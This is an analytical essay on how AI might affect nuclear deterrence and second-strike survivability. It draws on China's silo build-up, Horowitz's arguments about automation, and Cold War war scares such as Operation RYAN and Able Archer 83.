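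Defenders can make an attacker less certain of success by using netting over roads, decoys and faster launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that these do not require AI as good as the attacker's. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is optimistic about tracking moving targets but adds that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or counter it. Geist goes further, arguing that some of the attacker's problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure about that.

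How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it hopes to gain. Most academics in the field think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, since the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government with that aim might value an attack it knew would be imperfect, though it would still have to accept losing two cities. There is some historical reason to expect restraint, since the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

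These objections are weakest if AI improves so fast that rivals have no time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a rival's force may be exposed for a while. Better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects could expose that force without anyone outside the country noticing. But armed forces would still have to test the technology, rewrite their plans and persuade a leader to act, and all of that takes longer than training a model.

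### Acting before the capability exists

A rival can respond before any of this works. The American Physical Society notes that missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, whereas its "negative strategic and arms race implications are felt immediately." Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and must stay useful for another decade, so planners have to guess what a rival will have in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst. Russia has announced several weapons designed to get around American defences, including the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo. American defence officials report that China justifies decoys, manoeuvring warheads and other technology in the same way.

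Pimpale expects fear of an AI lead to have similar effects. A country that thinks it will lose its deterrent could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert and rely more on launch on warning. Winter-Levy, who doubts that the deterrent would be lost, shares this worry. Driving launchers faster and giving junior commanders the authority to fire in case the leadership is cut off both make accidents more likely. These steps could protect a country's ability to retaliate if the threat materializes, but if it doesn't, they add danger without any benefit.

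A more drastic response is to attack the rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable any project that threatens to give one country dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres. American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme are one precedent, although Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

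Pimpale warns that sabotage would work only before the leading country had trained its most capable systems. That makes a mistake more likely, since a government would have to act when it had the least evidence that its deterrent was in danger. Pimpale also thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

Others doubt the premise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain exactly how AI would upset the balance of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that dominance may require a large lead, which is hard to achieve when a rival can steal the leading model or sabotage its development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking.) But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Geist and Lohn's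 worry about tracking systems that only seem to work, and they think belief in AI dominance gives governments a reason for preventive war.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND see serious danger in a race driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Another RAND study, reported in the newsletter Import AI, found that the chance of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government could therefore attack a rival's data centres to prevent a disarming strike that the rival could never have carried out.

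## Estimating what the other government believes about its own forces

After working out how safe a force is, an assessor still has to estimate how safe its owner believes it is. Leaders do not publish their briefings on how many of their weapons would survive an attack, so outsiders have to infer their beliefs from official doctrine, the writing of military strategists, the forces the country buys and the way it operates them.

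### Reading the evidence

Official doctrine is easy to find, but analysts can read too much into what it leaves out. In 2013 a Chinese defence white paper omitted the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some foreign analysts suspected that China was dropping it. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that only the paper's format had changed. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, notes that the white papers of 2019 and 2025 repeat the promise. American documents can cause the same confusion. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military has a much shorter nuclear section than before, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that it now concentrates on new information. The Pentagon may therefore still hold earlier judgements that the report omits.

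Strategists write more openly than governments about particular threats, but leaders may not listen to them. For their 2015 article, Cunningham and Fravel read Chinese doctrinal texts and more than sixty articles from a military journal. They also interviewed military and civilian experts, but not the officers who plan and operate China's nuclear missiles, whom they could not reach. Some texts may also be aimed at foreigners. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force lists conventional attacks that might justify nuclear threats, and the analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks the list could be a bluff to deter such attacks. Cheng adds that China restricts discussion of nuclear weapons, so its leaders can probably tolerate the views that appear in print.

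Weapons are better evidence of what leaders believe than their statements are, because weapons cost money. But weapons may reflect what leaders believed years earlier, and the same weapon can serve several purposes. Alert practices are a better guide to current beliefs, though they are harder to observe. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles, after decades of storing the two separately. A country might do this to strike first or to retaliate faster. China's missile exercises simulate an enemy nuclear attack and the resulting radioactive contamination, which suggests that it plans to retaliate, though a government hiding a plan to strike first might run the same exercises.

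An action is stronger evidence that a government fears for its nuclear force if a confident government would be less likely to take it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is fearful. If 80 percent of fearful governments would build new silos, but so would 60 percent of confident ones, finding new silos should raise the assessor's estimate from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If 80 percent of fearful governments would secretly build hundreds of decoys, but only 10 percent of confident ones would, finding the decoys should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 89 percent.

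### China's long acceptance of a small force

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981. In 1991 it had only four of these missiles in silos. In Wu's model, China's ability to retaliate was still far from assured in 2010. Yet China did not greatly expand its force after the United States announced a plan for a national missile shield in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

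This calm has at least three possible explanations. Chinese leaders may have thought that a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, they may not have known how exposed their weapons were, or they may have known but lacked the money to do more. Chinese scholars also disagreed on what to call the strategy. Cunningham and Fravel report labels including "counter nuclear coercion", "minimum credible deterrence" and "first-strike uncertainty", which imply different numbers of surviving weapons.

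In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its strategy of assured retaliation and add missiles and warheads that could reach the United States. They found Chinese strategists surprisingly relaxed about the prospect of a crisis turning nuclear. The strategists thought the stakes in any clash would be too low for either side to risk nuclear war, and that the United States would not need nuclear weapons because its conventional forces were stronger. They also dismissed the possibility that American conventional attacks could accidentally damage China's nuclear forces. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), the Chinese experts Tong Zhao and Li Bin were more worried. They called the risk of unintended escalation "real and growing", though less serious for China than many foreigners believed.

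Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, found that Chinese strategists increasingly saw America's non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The strategists were also more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, partly because it was developing lower-yield ones and partly because China's conventional forces had grown stronger. That change in the conventional balance weakened one of the reasons for the optimism of 2015.

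The fear of missile defence is older and better documented than the fear of new sensors. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) lists surveillance satellites among the American advances that could expose China's weapons, along with more accurate warheads and conventional missiles that the United States might base nearby. But a Jamestown Foundation survey of Chinese writing found that experts were still debating in 2025 how far AI-aided conventional weapons threaten the nuclear force and how well remote sensing works under the sea, so there is no single Chinese view on whether the oceans are becoming transparent.

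### New silos and early warning

In 2021, foreign researchers studying satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern and western China. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's latest estimate put the total still in the low 600s at the end of 2024. Production had slowed, but the Pentagon still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also thought China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos.

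Silos cannot move, but building them in large numbers can make sense for a government worried about surviving an attack. China has built roughly 300, so an attacker sending two warheads to each would need 600. If each pair had a 96 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 12 silos would survive on average. If only 100 of the 300 held missiles and the attacker could not tell which, about four missiles would survive, and the attacker would have used 400 warheads on empty silos.

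Zhao argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence, since China could have bought manoeuvring missiles or better decoys instead. Those would do more to help each missile get through, but having more missiles also helps, because America's 44 interceptors would run out after 11 targets if it fired four at each. The silos are therefore very consistent with a Chinese fear of being disarmed, and fairly consistent with a fear of missile defence.

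Early warning may be more revealing. Chinese strategists traditionally held that a country able to absorb an attack and retaliate does not need it. According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon now says that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that a command centre would receive the alert in three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon saw this as practice for launching from silos on warning of an attack. A government that prepares to do this presumably doubts that enough of its silos would survive an attack. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting the practice for part of its force, but says it is unclear how much confirmation its leaders would require before firing.

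Some of the doubt may be about China's own missiles and crews. Xi Jinping has repeatedly purged the commanders of the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's land-based missiles, and Cheng reads this as a sign that Xi lacks confidence in the force's readiness. In September 2024 China fired a missile into the Pacific, its first such test outside its territory in 44 years. The analyst Decker Eveleth suggests that one purpose may have been to show the leadership that the force was reliable. A leader who suspected that a third of his missiles would fail would want more of them even if American sensors had not improved.

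### Rival explanations of the build-up

Kakihara (2026) sorts the explanations into four schools: assured retaliation, a nuclear shield for regional operations, great-power politics, and a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. The table lists bureaucratic interests separately from the political explanation, because a military may want more weapons for its own reasons.

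| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Hundreds of silos, early warning, strategists' growing concern about American weapons | American forces improved gradually, while the build-up was sudden |
| Status and political influence | Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status; a 2025 parade showed land, sea and air weapons together for the first time | Officials denied that a significant expansion was happening |
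| A freer hand over Taiwan | Some Chinese writers say the no-first-use promise would leave China too passive in a war there | Chinese sources contain little direct discussion of such a plan |
| Bureaucratic interests | Xi lifted earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear programmes | This does not explain why he lifted them |

Zhao makes the fullest case for a political explanation of China's nuclear buildup. He argues that Xi expected American hostility to grow as China caught up, and concluded early in his rule that a stronger arsenal would make Washington more cautious. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation. Xi often tells officials to plan for extreme scenarios. In March 2021 he ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. Zhao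 thinks Xi's repression at home and assertiveness abroad helped produce the Western hostility he had predicted.

As further evidence, Zhao notes that many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still don't understand its military purpose. Just before the silos became public, senior experts were arguing that China's deterrent remained largely credible. China's government also never blamed American weapons for the expansion, although this would have put pressure on Washington, and state media said the silos were windmills.

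The experts' surprise shows that outsiders cannot safely treat the opinions of Chinese strategists as those of China's leaders. The leaders may still have feared a disarming strike, since the military may have secretly given them a bleaker assessment. The denials are also weak evidence. Zhao says Beijing used them to deflect pressure and gain time, while counting on American intelligence to notice the growth.

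Goldstein (2022) argues in *Raising the minimum* that Beijing worries American officials think their nuclear superiority could force China to back down in a war over Taiwan. China therefore wants an arsenal large enough to convince even the most hawkish of them otherwise. This use of nuclear weapons is defensive, but it would also make a conventional attack on Taiwan easier, so both fear and ambitions over Taiwan could explain China's nuclear buildup.

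The evidence is strong that China's leaders came to see their old force as inadequate, but much weaker on whether better American surveillance changed their minds. In the terms of Schelling's model, Fravel and colleagues mostly describe a change in what China would lose if it were attacked first. If they are right, China should feel safer as it fills its silos. Zhao mostly describes a change in how likely Xi thinks an attack is, in which case the new weapons will reassure Xi only if the United States also seems less hostile.

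### Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and India

Russia has about 4,300 warheads and still worries about being disarmed. Its 2020 decree on nuclear deterrence allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its nuclear response. This condition suggests that Russia's leaders think such an attack is possible, though it is also meant to deter one. Horowitz connects Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to a belief that Russia's conventional forces are inferior, which would make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

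North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law is good evidence that Kim Jong Un fears an attack on the leadership, but poor evidence that the strike would happen automatically, because North Korea benefits if its enemies believe it would, whether or not that is true.

In January 2017, Pakistan first tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads. Its military said the Ababeel was meant to keep Pakistan's missiles survivable as missile defences spread in the region. India was then far from having a reliable national missile defence. It is unclear from the announcement whether Pakistan was planning for a future threat or overestimating a present one.

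India may be at more risk of false confidence. Its cabinet stated in January 2003 that India would not use nuclear weapons first but would answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation, a policy that depends on enough of its force and leadership surviving the attack. In November 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi celebrated the first deterrence patrol of INS *Arihant*, India's first missile submarine. Because India had only one, it had no missile submarine at sea whenever *Arihant* was in port. But Modi had little reason to mention such gaps when announcing a success, so his speech does not show that Indian planners overlooked them.

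### Why beliefs drift away from capability

A government that finds no sign of a rival tracking its weapons may have learned little if such tracking rarely leaves a trace. Suppose a navy thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival can follow its submarines. If the methods involved would leave a trace 90 percent of the time, finding none should cut the estimate to about 2 percent. If they would leave a trace only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. Years of uneventful patrols can make officers feel much safer than an 18 percent risk warrants, while a nervous government may still be unable to rule out that its submarines can be followed.

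Military planners try to avoid false confidence by assuming the worst at each step, but together these assumptions can produce an estimate that is far more pessimistic than any one of them. In the earlier example of a country with 200 warheads on land, 65 arrive if the chances of surviving, receiving orders and getting past the defences are 40, 90 and 90 percent. A cautious planner might use 25, 60 and 60 percent instead, which leaves 18. If each figure has a one in ten chance of really being that low, and the three are independent, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three are. A leader who sees only the final number would not know that it depends on such an unlikely combination.

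For decades, American intelligence agencies expected China to build weapons faster than it did, but their more recent estimates have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." In 2021 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that China's missile programme could give it "a de facto first-strike capability." Goldstein calls this a gross exaggeration, because China could not destroy America's missile submarines.

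Developers add to the confusion by overselling their systems. A company or laboratory that wants money for a submarine detector has reason to publicise its best trial and say little about false alarms. The rival's intelligence service reads these claims, and the rival's navy may repeat them to win funds for quieter submarines. The Chinese articles that gave a submarine a 5 percent chance of surviving could alarm officials who never see the calculations behind them.

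Governments also mislead each other on purpose. A country that can track its rival's launchers, and might want to strike them, gains by keeping quiet, because the rival would change its routes if it knew. But a country without this ability may gain by claiming to have it, since the claim could intimidate the rival or make it waste money. How an analyst should interpret a claim therefore depends on whether governments with a working system are more likely to announce one than governments without. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 percent estimate that the system works, and thinks a government with a working system would announce it 10 percent of the time and a government without one 30 percent. An announcement should then lower the estimate to 8 percent. If the two rates were swapped, it should raise the estimate to 43 percent.

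A government may exaggerate the safety of its nuclear forces to deter an attack, or exaggerate the danger to them to win limits on a rival's missile defences. When China released unusual details about its DF-5B missile in 2025, Andrew Scobell of the United States Institute of Peace took it as a sign of insecurity, according to The Cipher Brief's *Beijing's Rare Disclosure on DF-5B Missile Signals Shift in Nuclear Messaging*. But a government that was proud of its missile could have released the same details.

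### Whether less confident governments take more risks with AI

Horowitz expects governments that are less confident they could retaliate to use AI more dangerously. Automation offers speed, and uncrewed vehicles can stay at sea or in the air longer than crewed ones, but both may be unreliable. A government sure it could retaliate has little reason to accept that trade-off, while one that expects to lose its force or its leaders within minutes may think an unreliable system is better than none. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted to use such systems than the United States, whose senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system.

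Trust in the technology also changes over time. Horowitz expects hype periods and trust gaps to give way eventually to a third stage, in which expectations match how well the system works. His example of a trust gap is from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading ones available. He expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm is strong enough to put a system into service but serious faults remain. Very slow progress would be safer because armed forces would not adopt the system, and very fast progress might be safer because the faults would disappear sooner.

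A rival watching from outside can go through the same cycle at a different time. Early hype about a submarine-tracking program may lead it to overestimate the threat to its submarines. If the program then fails publicly and the country that built it quietly fixes the faults, the rival may go on dismissing the program for years after it begins to work, wrongly confident that its submarines are safe.

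Horowitz himself gives reasons to doubt that insecure governments will rush to automate. Armed forces want reliable systems, and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. A worried government can also protect its forces in other ways. If China's new silos make its leaders more confident, the build-up that alarms Washington could make China less likely to use AI recklessly.

Researchers could test Horowitz's argument by estimating each government's confidence in its second-strike force from its doctrine, weapons and alert practices, and then checking separately what it lets AI do. They would have to leave automation out of the estimate. Otherwise they could treat Russia's uncrewed weapons as proof that it feels insecure, and then use that insecurity to explain the weapons. They would also need to follow each country over time to see whether it became more cautious with AI after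 its force became less vulnerable.

China is the most useful case for testing Horowitz's argument. Its force is probably becoming harder to destroy, so his argument implies that its leaders will grow more cautious if they also become more confident in it. But the Jamestown Foundation finds that early warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI, because the data must be processed quickly. If China let software play a large part in launch decisions after its leaders had become confident in their force, that would count against Horowitz, whereas using AI only to sort data and having people check the results would fit his argument.

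Horowitz also thinks autocrats may automate their nuclear forces because they distrust their own soldiers, even if their weapons are secure from attack. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. All three have missile submarines that are hard to find, which fits his argument that countries with secure forces have less reason to automate. But all three are also democracies, so their pledge fits either explanation. Xi agreed to human control in a meeting with President Biden in November 2024, although China is an autocracy and its force was less secure than those of the three democracies. His agreement is only weak evidence against both explanations, because other governments cannot see how much a country's nuclear systems rely on software.

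## Learning from war scares in which an attack was wrongly feared

Some of the archives from old war scares have since opened, so an assessor can compare what a frightened government believed with what its rival was actually doing. The governments in the cases below made different mistakes. Americans in the 1950s overestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union would soon have. China in 1969 and the Soviet Union in the early 1980s were right that their forces had serious weaknesses, but their main mistake was misjudging what the enemy intended.

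### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union showed off new long-range bombers over Moscow, and American analysts inferred that it would soon have several hundred. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many expected it to pull ahead in missiles too. A force that large might have destroyed America's bombers on their bases. But the Soviet Union built far fewer bombers than predicted, and in 1961 it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire.

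According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, photographs from the U-2 spy plane ended the mistaken fear of a bomber gap and showed that Moscow was not rushing to build missiles. The Corona satellites, which began photographing the whole country in the summer of 1960, ended the fear of a missile gap. The same article notes, citing Press, that American estimates of existing Soviet forces were very accurate, and that the fierce arguments were over forecasts. Photographs cannot show future production, but a country has to build dozens of bombers before it can field hundreds, so each new set of pictures made the worst forecasts harder to defend.

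Surveillance can therefore reduce false fear, but the U-2 photographs that reassured Washington also gave Moscow more reason for justified fear. American planners often requested the flights and used the photographs to choose targets, which made Soviet bases easier to hit.

### China in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union reinforced the border, and after another clash in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Similar hints reached the press and other communist governments. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and the two governments agreed to hold talks.

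China's leaders suspected that the talks with the Soviet Union were a cover for a surprise attack. Before the Soviet negotiators arrived on 20 October, Mao Zedong left Beijing for Wuhan and his deputy Lin Biao went to Suzhou. Lin put the armed forces on alert, and about 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 ships left their usual positions. No attack came, and the talks began. It is still unclear how seriously Moscow had considered a strike.

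China's leaders had reason to fear an attack, since the Soviet Union had deliberately threatened China, but they were wrong to expect one on that particular date. The Soviet threats helped persuade China to negotiate, but they also frightened its leaders so much that they believed the negotiations were a trick. Moving the leaders and forces made them harder to destroy, but a Soviet analyst who saw nearly a million soldiers moving could have concluded that China was about to attack. The immediate alarm ended when the talks began without an attack, but China remained afraid and spent years afterwards digging shelters under its cities.

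### The origin of RYAN

The Soviet war scare of the early 1980s is better documented and more disputed. The fullest official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and reached a much less alarming conclusion.

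In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made getting early warning of such an attack the KGB's top priority. This effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Miles traces the worry partly to 1941, when Germany's surprise invasion caught the Soviet Union unprepared. The generation that ran the Soviet armed forces in the 1980s had lived through it.

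Andropov may not have believed the strongest version of his own warning. According to East German records that Miles cites, he told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for a war they did not want to start. He expected them to seek a position so strong that they could win without fighting.

Some of the fear was justified. According to the Board, only 15 to 18 percent of Soviet missile submarines were normally at sea, and no long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off. The Walker spy ring had also given the Soviet navy evidence that its submarines could be tracked. About 95 percent of the silo-based force could fire within minutes, but the United States was developing missiles accurate enough to threaten the silos.

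Other fears were based on wrong information about American weapons. The Pershing II, a missile that NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983, had a range of 1,800 km and could not reach Moscow from there. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km, enough to hit command posts around Moscow with very little warning.

### What officers had to report

KGB stations in the United States received instructions in 1982, and shorter versions soon went to Western Europe. The lists covered military preparations and much of ordinary life. The examples on the left come from Miles and the Board, and the innocent explanations on the right are illustrative.

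| What officers had to watch for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Full car parks at government offices and officials leaving dinners abruptly | A budget deadline or a political scandal |
| More maintenance on nuclear missiles, and protective suits for troops | Routine servicing or training |
| Blood drives and spot checks on fallout shelters | A shortage in hospitals, or a normal inspection |
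| Museums closing and archives moving to hardened buildings | Renovation |
| Unusual movements of gold, jewellery and paintings | A change in prices |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Disease, or expensive feed |

A long enough list of warning indicators will produce alarms in peacetime. Miles reports that the final version, which the KGB and its allies agreed on only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about three would appear on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 95 percent. To recognize preparations for a real attack, the KGB needed to know how many more indicators would appear before one, but it had no past nuclear attack from which to learn that.

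In February 1983, the KGB told its London station to report every two weeks on any preparations for an attack, even if there was nothing new. This was sensible in principle, because steady reports of no preparations are evidence of peace. But the KGB also estimated that NATO would attack seven to ten days after a preliminary decision to do so, so reports two weeks apart could miss the whole period. The London station also often failed to send the reports.

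### How collecting the signs fed the fear

None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the officers kept sending alarming material because headquarters kept asking for it. One forwarded a newspaper story about a local appeal for blood donors because blood drives were on RYAN's list of warning signs, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That same month, the London station sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper, and a junior officer sent another after hearing a BBC broadcast.

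KGB reports from abroad usually omitted their exact sources, and these also lacked context. A reader in Moscow could not easily tell that a "strategic" report was a press cutting, or that its author thought the exercise was foolish. The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. The process lacked a check on how many of the signs would have appeared even if nobody in Washington had been planning an attack.

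Involving allied services made it easier to count the same evidence twice. Andropov personally pressed Czechoslovakia to take part, and the documents in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* show the KGB and the Stasi working together on RYAN from 1981 to 1989. If several services with similar lists of warning signs read the same newspaper, their reports could look like independent confirmation.

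The United States may have accidentally added to the problem. The FBI told the Board that some American agencies running double agents had passed the Soviets material about military plans that could suggest preparations for a first strike. An operation meant to deceive Soviet intelligence on some narrower point may thus have supplied the kind of evidence RYAN was set up to collect.

### The VRYAN score

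The name VRYAN adds the Russian word for "surprise" to RYAN, and many documents use both names for the same effort. The Board also uses VRYAN for a computer model that the KGB began developing in the mid-1970s, before Andropov's warning. The model was meant to detect when the Soviet Union had become so weak that the United States might be tempted to attack.

The KGB's computer model held about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees fed it new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. Outsiders still don't know the individual items or their weights, so they can't reproduce the calculation.

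The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

- **70** gave a desirable margin of safety.
- **60** was enough to be safe from an American first strike.
- **45** was the Soviet score by 1984.
- **40** was the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

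One source, whose identity is redacted, said that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. The Board did not treat this as established policy. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, once a month, but only a few members may have dealt with them. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not connected to military operations.

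A single score of this kind is a poor measure of whether a country could retaliate. A poor harvest or a shortage of foreign currency might lower the score without making the country's submarines any easier to find. A larger economy also gives an attacker little reason to strike first if the other side could still retaliate with a few hundred warheads. The score was also circular, because the KGB started from the premise that a sufficiently superior United States would be inclined to attack. Data on budgets or harvests could not test that premise, and AI advisers built on untested assumptions would have the same weakness.

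The Board faced the question of how much retaliation is enough when it examined American simulations designed to approximate the model. In those simulations, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The remaining force of about 1,500 warheads was disastrously small for fighting a nuclear war but far more than enough to deter one.

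Miles doubts that RYAN was ready to guide policy in 1983. East German records describe it as a research project inside a KGB institute, with officials still arguing about the indicators and whether computers could do the work at all. In October 1983, a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken." The head of East German foreign intelligence considered RYAN a waste of time.

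The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the East German papers mostly concern the shared system for spotting an imminent attack, while the Board's scores concern the long-term balance, which the KGB may have kept to itself. But other historians can consult Miles's documents and not the Board's sources on the scoring, so the Board's account of VRYAN deserves less confidence than its exact numbers suggest. The evidence that the KGB collected signs of an attack is stronger. Its headquarters was demanding reports by 1983, and those reports could alarm a reader whether or not a finished computer system ever processed them.

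### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report written after the exercise to correct accounts that give 2 November as the start date. In the scenario, Soviet troops invade West Germany and use chemical weapons. NATO responds with a few nuclear strikes and, when those fail to stop the advance, an all-out attack.

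Parts of the exercise were new. It used new message formats and simulated a climb from normal readiness to general alert, according to a British intelligence summary republished by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for the release of secret documents. In earlier years the exercise had begun at general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, according to the Board.

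Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in previous years. The Board reports that some air units stopped all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. The Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence missions. On 8 or 9 November, KGB stations in Western Europe received a telegram with questions about alerts at American bases. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response.

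The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or retaliate against one. It was less sure how worried the Soviets were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, and the Board thought the mixed reaction might mean that Moscow was unsure what NATO was doing.

Miles finds little sign that Soviet leaders thought an attack was coming. The East German military knew much of the Able Archer scenario in advance and told its leaders that the scenario did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise was barely more than a page long. Former Soviet commanders and officials, including some who would have had to know about any plan to strike first, later denied that anyone had expected an attack. The Politburo met after Soviet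 forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. Miles also notes that officers quickly dismissed a false missile alarm in September.

One of these arguments depends on a disputed date. Miles says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be a strange time for a frightened government to relax. But the Board says that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th. The Politburo's silence on 15 November is weak evidence, because the exercise had by then ended without an attack. The lack of any known record of an emergency meeting during the exercise is stronger evidence, although the files that might contain one are mostly closed.

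The Warsaw Pact's extensive intelligence on NATO best explains the calm that Miles describes. The Stasi had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no preparations for war. A Soviet General Staff officer later said that his colleagues listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. If so, espionage and eavesdropping reassured the Soviet leadership, as the U-2 had reassured the Americans.

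Some Soviet evidence supports the opposing view. The National Security Archive cites a complaint, in a confidential February 1984 article in the General Staff's journal, that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. The article shows professional concern about being taken by surprise, but an officer could have written it without having believed in November 1983 that war was days away.

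Miles and the Board both describe Soviet leaders who feared that the United States was gaining a decisive advantage and might one day be able to disarm them. Both also accept that some Soviet units went on alert. They disagree about whether this longer-term fear led the Soviets to believe that this exercise was the attack. On present evidence, the top leaders probably did not believe it, but some commanders in East Germany and Poland took precautions that would have been very dangerous if the Americans had copied them.

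### How Washington read the fear

American analysts also had a chance to correct the error and mostly missed it. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war and that their talk of one was propaganda. According to a memo by Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and saw neither as a reason to change course. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking them.

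The Board criticised the analysts more for offering only one explanation than for choosing the wrong one. It wanted them to set out three (propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and genuine fear) and to estimate how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. If an analyst gave genuine fear only a one-in-five chance, but thought that wrongly dismissing it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting it, the expected harm from dismissing it would be two and a half times the expected harm from taking it seriously.

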